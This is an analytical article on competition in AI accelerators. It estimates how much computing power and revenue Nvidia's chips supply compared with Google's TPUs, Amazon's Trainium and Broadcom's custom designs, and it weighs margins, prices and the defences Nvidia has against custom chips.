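Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided a little over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's chips made up much of the rest. Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its TPUs, according to Epoch AI. Those figures leave out Microsoft's and Meta's own chips, which are far fewer.

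Shipments of custom chips have since grown quickly. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimated that Broadcom shipped 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled to the equivalent of two million H100s because the newer chips are more powerful.

For comparison, Nvidia's sales can be roughly converted into H100 equivalents. A GB200 chip costs about $37,500 and does the work of 2.5 H100s, which comes to $15,000 per H100 equivalent. Networking brought in $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, about 16 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026*. If that share held a year later, Nvidia sold about $90 billion of chips and systems, equivalent to six million H100s. TPUs would then have supplied about a quarter of the new computing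 power from the two companies.

The TPU share is much smaller when measured in money. At about $12,000 each, 800,000 TPUs cost Google $9.6 billion, about a tenth of the two companies' combined chip sales. The same number of Nvidia chips would have cost about $30 billion.

These estimates could be well off. Most of Epoch AI's ranges run from about two-thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it, which would put TPUs' share of new computing anywhere from 18 to 33 percent. Nvidia's newest chips also deliver more work per dollar than the GB200, which would make the TPU share smaller. The Trainium figures are the least certain. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million in March 2026, after Amazon published its own number. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36 percent after changing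 its assumptions about which TPU versions Google was buying.

A chip's rated speed is also an imperfect measure of the useful work it does. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training models and less accurate for running them, where memory speed often matters more.

Forecasts vary even more widely. MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026) reported in February that the bank UBS expected Google's partners to ship 3.7 million TPUs in 2026. Broadcom shipped about 1.3 million in the second and third quarters combined. Even if it shipped as many in the first quarter as in the second, it would have to ship around two million in the fourth to reach that total.

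The research firm Omdia expects custom chips to outsell graphics processors in 2028, with 10.5 million sold against 10.1 million, according to Sina's *Omdia：2028年AI-ASIC出货量超GPU* (2026). If each custom chip did half as much work as a graphics processor, custom chips would supply about a third of that year's new computing power.

### When a buyer becomes a seller

Google designed TPUs for itself, later rented them out through its cloud business, and is now letting outsiders own them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) still counts every TPU as Google's, but Epoch AI plans to change this because Broadcom intends to sell TPUs to customers such as Anthropic. In April 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders that Amazon might also sell racks of its chips to other companies.

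Google selling TPUs to other companies is more serious for Nvidia than a hyperscaler making chips for its own use. A company that needs 20,000 accelerators could never recover the cost of designing its own, but if it can buy TPUs, whose design Google has already paid for, it has an alternative to Nvidia.

Prices would not necessarily fall to what Google pays for its chips. On paper, a TPU v7 does nine-tenths of a GB200's work, so a customer would save money at any price below about $33,750. If Google charged $25,000, the customer would pay about a quarter less than for the same work from Nvidia, and Google would earn $13,000 per chip before design and support costs. Google would therefore have little reason to start a price war, particularly while it can't make enough chips for its own use.

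AI clouds and developers may also hesitate to rely on Google or Amazon for chips, their most important supply, because both companies compete with them by renting out computing power and developing AI models. Anthropic accepts that risk and spreads it by using TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's chips. A smaller company would find it harder to maintain software for three kinds of chip.

### What Broadcom and TSMC gain

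Broadcom helps design Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's chips. The Machine Behind AI's *Chip Design*, an online guide, puts Broadcom's share of the market for custom AI chip design services at about 70 percent and Marvell's at about 25 percent.

Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter to 2 August 2026, up from $5.2 billion a year earlier, according to 0dev's *Anthropic and OpenAI to Overtake Google as Broadcom's Top AI ASIC Clients*. Broadcom expects $115 billion in 2027 and $230 billion in 2028, and expects Anthropic and OpenAI to become its two largest customers for custom AI chips. Anthropic plans to add one gigawatt of TPUs in 2026 and five in 2027.

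If Broadcom's customers get about three times as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's, as the TPU figures imply, $115 billion spent with Broadcom would buy as much as roughly $350 billion spent with Nvidia. For comparison, Nvidia's forecast implies sales of around $740 billion in its next fiscal year. The $350 billion figure is too high, because part of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from networking chips and TPUs may be slower in practice than on paper. Even if the true figure were half as large, custom chips would be doing work that might otherwise have brought Nvidia well over $100 billion in sales.

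Broadcom earns a smaller margin on custom AI chips than Nvidia does on its own chips. Epoch AI assumes a gross margin of 50 to 65 percent on TPUs. Broadcom's chip division had a gross margin of about 67 percent in the quarter to August 2025, and the company's overall margin is higher because it also sells software. In December 2025, Broadcom warned that growing AI sales would lower its overall margin, and its shares fell 11 percent the next day.

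When a buyer replaces one GB200 with 1.1 TPUs, which do the same work on paper, Nvidia loses about $28,000 of gross profit. The buyer pays Broadcom roughly $13,300 for the TPUs, and Broadcom keeps perhaps $7,700 of that. Broadcom gains about a quarter of what Nvidia loses, and most of the rest stays with the buyer.

TSMC manufactures both Nvidia's chips and the custom ones, so it earns money whichever wins, as do the memory makers. An investor who expects custom chips to win might find TSMC a safer choice than Broadcom, which Google could bypass as it bypassed Nvidia.

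Broadcom also faces limits. "We can ship significantly more," chief executive Hock Tan told analysts in September, according to Millward. Tan's outlook reflected scarce supplies and doubts about whether customers would have data centres ready for the chips. Nvidia's customers need the same sites and electricity, so a company that runs out of both has to choose which chips to install in the space it has.

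### What Nvidia has lost so far

Any damage from custom chips should show most clearly in Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers, since they are the customers with chips of their own. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion of data-centre products Nvidia sold in the quarter to October 2026, about 71 percent more than a year earlier. Other customers bought the remaining $47.5 billion, up 195 percent. That increase means other customers bought about $16.1 billion in the earlier quarter, which leaves about $35.1 billion of Nvidia's $51.2 billion in data-centre sales for hyperscalers.

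Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta raised their capital spending by 84 percent, to more than $210 billion, while Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew more slowly. Those sales equaled about 31 percent of the four companies' spending a year earlier and about 29 percent in 2026. If the ratio had held, Nvidia would have sold them about $4.5 billion more in the quarter, or 4 percent of its total sales.

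Custom chips are one likely reason among several. Memory became much more expensive, which raised the price of ordinary servers as well as AI ones. The companies also spent more on buildings and power, Nvidia's quarter ended almost a month after theirs, and its hyperscaler category may not match those four companies exactly.

Hyperscalers also rent Nvidia chips from AI clouds such as CoreWeave. Nvidia probably counts its sales to CoreWeave as sales to other customers, but Microsoft provided two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Some of the 195 percent growth may therefore come from hyperscaler demand. Tunguz noted the same pattern in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter* for the quarter to July, when sales to hyperscalers rose 13 percent from the previous quarter and sales to everyone else rose 25 percent.

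Nvidia discloses how much its largest customers buy, but not who they are. Three direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 percent of its revenue in the six months to July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales*. Nvidia's revenue for the period was about $178 billion, so the largest customer bought about $28 billion. A direct customer may be a server maker such as Foxconn, which puts the chips into machines for several cloud companies. The figures therefore can't show how much Nvidia would lose if Google or Amazon stopped buying.

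#### Whether the average margin hides a discount

Hyperscalers could already be getting lower prices without Nvidia's overall margin falling, because customers with less bargaining power have grown from about 31 percent to 44 percent of its data-centre sales.

The change in customer mix probably had little effect on Nvidia's average margin. If Nvidia's margin is 72 percent on a GB200 rack sold for $3.2 million, the low end of SemiAnalysis's estimate, the rack costs it about $900,000, and its margin at the high end, $3.5 million, is about 74.4 percent. A shift of 13 percentage points towards the customers who pay more would then raise the average margin by only about 0.3 points, but it rose 1.4 points. The change in mix could explain the whole rise only if Nvidia's margin on other customers were about 11 points higher than on hyperscalers.

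A more ordinary cause is that Blackwell, the chip generation that made up most of Nvidia's sales, had become cheaper to produce by 2026. Falling production costs had been raising Nvidia's margin since early 2025.

Nvidia can also give AI developers a discount without lowering its gross margin, by investing in them. SemiAnalysis argued in November 2025 that Nvidia preferred this to cutting prices, which would reduce its margin and alarm shareholders. By that reckoning, OpenAI had saved about 30 percent on all its Nvidia chips before using any TPUs. That figure probably overstates the discount, because buying OpenAI shares amounts to a discount only to the extent that Nvidia overpaid for them. But access to money was valuable to OpenAI, and the possibility of buying TPUs may have helped it get better terms.

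### How Nvidia defends itself

Nvidia could keep its customers by cutting its price, which is P in the break-even formula N > F / (rP − c). Most of its defences instead affect the cost of designing a custom chip (F), the cost of making one (c) or the share of a merchant chip's work that a custom chip does (r).

| Defence | Effect on the calculation |
|---|---|
| Releasing a new model every year | Lowers r and leaves each custom design fewer chips over which to spread F |
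| Improving its software | Lowers r and raises F |
| Booking supply early | Raises c and limits how many chips a rival can make |
| Selling to smaller buyers | Changes none of the terms, but these customers need too few chips to break even |
| Letting custom chips connect to its systems | Raises r and may lower F, but Nvidia collects part of c |

#### A new model every year

Nvidia's yearly schedule is expensive for anyone trying to keep up. In the earlier example, a buyer that needed 300,000 chips over two years would spend $1 billion on a design, save $5,000 a chip and come out $500 million ahead. If the buyer had to replace the design after one year to match Nvidia's next model, it would pay for two designs, save the same $1.5 billion on the chips and lose $500 million.

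Nvidia spent $7.5 billion on research and development in the October quarter, 58 percent more than a year earlier but only about 6 percent of its sales. Hyperscalers can afford $1 billion for a chip design, but few can pay for several at once in the hope that one will match Nvidia's.

#### Software

Nvidia's software advantage is greatest among people who write their own programs and don't control their own data centres. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the chips that researchers name in published papers, and Nvidia still leads by a wide margin. Mentions of AMD's accelerators nearly doubled in a year, from 251 to 472, but Apple's computers had more, at 998.

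This is weak evidence about the largest buyers, because most of the authors are academics, who use whatever their university has. Google's engineers write software for TPUs every day, and a company that runs one model for millions of people can pay a team to adapt it to other chips. CUDA therefore protects Nvidia's sales to universities, start-ups and cloud customers better than its sales to Google's own AI teams.

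#### Booking supply early

Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments help it secure memory and manufacturing capacity that makers of custom chips also need. Rivals can still get both, as the doubling of TPU shipments shows. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), updated in November, says demand for AI chips continues to exceed supply. During such a shortage, a buyer that loses its place in TSMC's queue may have to buy from Nvidia even if its own chip is cheaper.

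#### Selling to smaller buyers

AI clouds, governments and ordinary companies mostly need too few chips to justify designing their own, so they are useful customers for Nvidia as hyperscalers build more of theirs. But some are financially weaker, and Nvidia has had to support several with investments and guarantees. The largest may also come to need enough chips to design their own. According to Millward, Tan told analysts that OpenAI and Anthropic were becoming hyperscalers. Both are now Broadcom customers.

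#### Connecting other companies' chips

Since 2025 Nvidia has offered NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' processors use the fast links that join Nvidia's chips into one large machine. Futurum Group listed Fujitsu and Intel as partners and said the chip designer Arm was adding the technology to its designs. Those companies make or design central processors, which work alongside Nvidia's accelerators rather than replacing them. But Amazon announced in December 2025 that it was designing its Trainium4 accelerator to use the links.

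NVLink Fusion makes custom chips more attractive, since Amazon does less work building its own connections and can place Trainium beside Nvidia's chips in the same racks. Nvidia earns something from machines it might otherwise have lost, but far less than it would from selling the accelerators.

#### Chips for running models

Nvidia has also moved into the work that custom chips do best. In December 2025 it agreed to pay about $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a start-up whose chips run models very quickly, and hired most of its leaders. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, had helped create Google's first TPU. A specialised Nvidia chip for running models lowers r on the steady work that hyperscalers would otherwise give to their own chips.

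### Whether the shortage is hiding a weaker position

The most pessimistic view is that Nvidia's high margin is weak evidence of a strong position, because chips are in short supply. Earlier estimates suggest that if its largest customers had unlimited supplies of their own chips, Nvidia could charge at most $14,400 to $19,200 for a GB200, about half its actual price or less. On this view, Google and Amazon pay the higher price because they can't get enough TPUs and Trainiums, and once they can, Nvidia will have to charge less or sell less. In *ASICs are coming for Nvidia's GPU dominance*, an analysis for the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, Joseph Chen (2026) thought custom chips could threaten Nvidia's dominance as early as 2027.

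If Nvidia had cut prices for hyperscalers alone by about 27 percent in its October quarter, the discount in the earlier example, its gross profit would have been $16 billion, or 18 percent, lower, assuming they bought the same number of chips. Its gross margin would have been about 71 percent. Cutting their prices by nearly half, to match the $19,200 cap, would have reduced gross profit by $29 billion and left a margin of about 66 percent.

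The first of those margins is almost the same as the 71 to 72 percent that Nvidia forecasts for the quarter to January 2027 and attributes to memory prices. It will therefore be hard to tell from the margin alone whether hyperscalers have started winning discounts.

Nvidia's defenders argue that custom chips have had years to take its business and haven't. Charlene Chen reported in June, in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (DIGITIMES, 2026), that Nvidia's dominance was spreading from training models to running them, which is the work Amazon, Meta and OpenAI have built chips to do. Even Google, which has the strongest custom chip, is among the cloud companies already running racks of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, as Blackwood noted.

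That is good evidence that custom chips can't do everything, but not that Nvidia can keep its current prices. Google's cloud customers ask for Nvidia's chips because their software already runs on them, and Google passes on the cost. For its own models, Google mostly uses TPUs. The evidence about running models also comes from a period of scarcity, when a company's market share depends on how many chips it can get made as well as on how many customers prefer them.

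Lower prices would reduce profit by less than the calculations suggest if customers responded by buying more. Nvidia would have to sell hyperscalers about 55 percent more chips at the lower price to recover the $16 billion. It might well do that in a year when hyperscalers' budgets rise by 84 percent, but it would have made those sales at the higher price if the shortage had continued.
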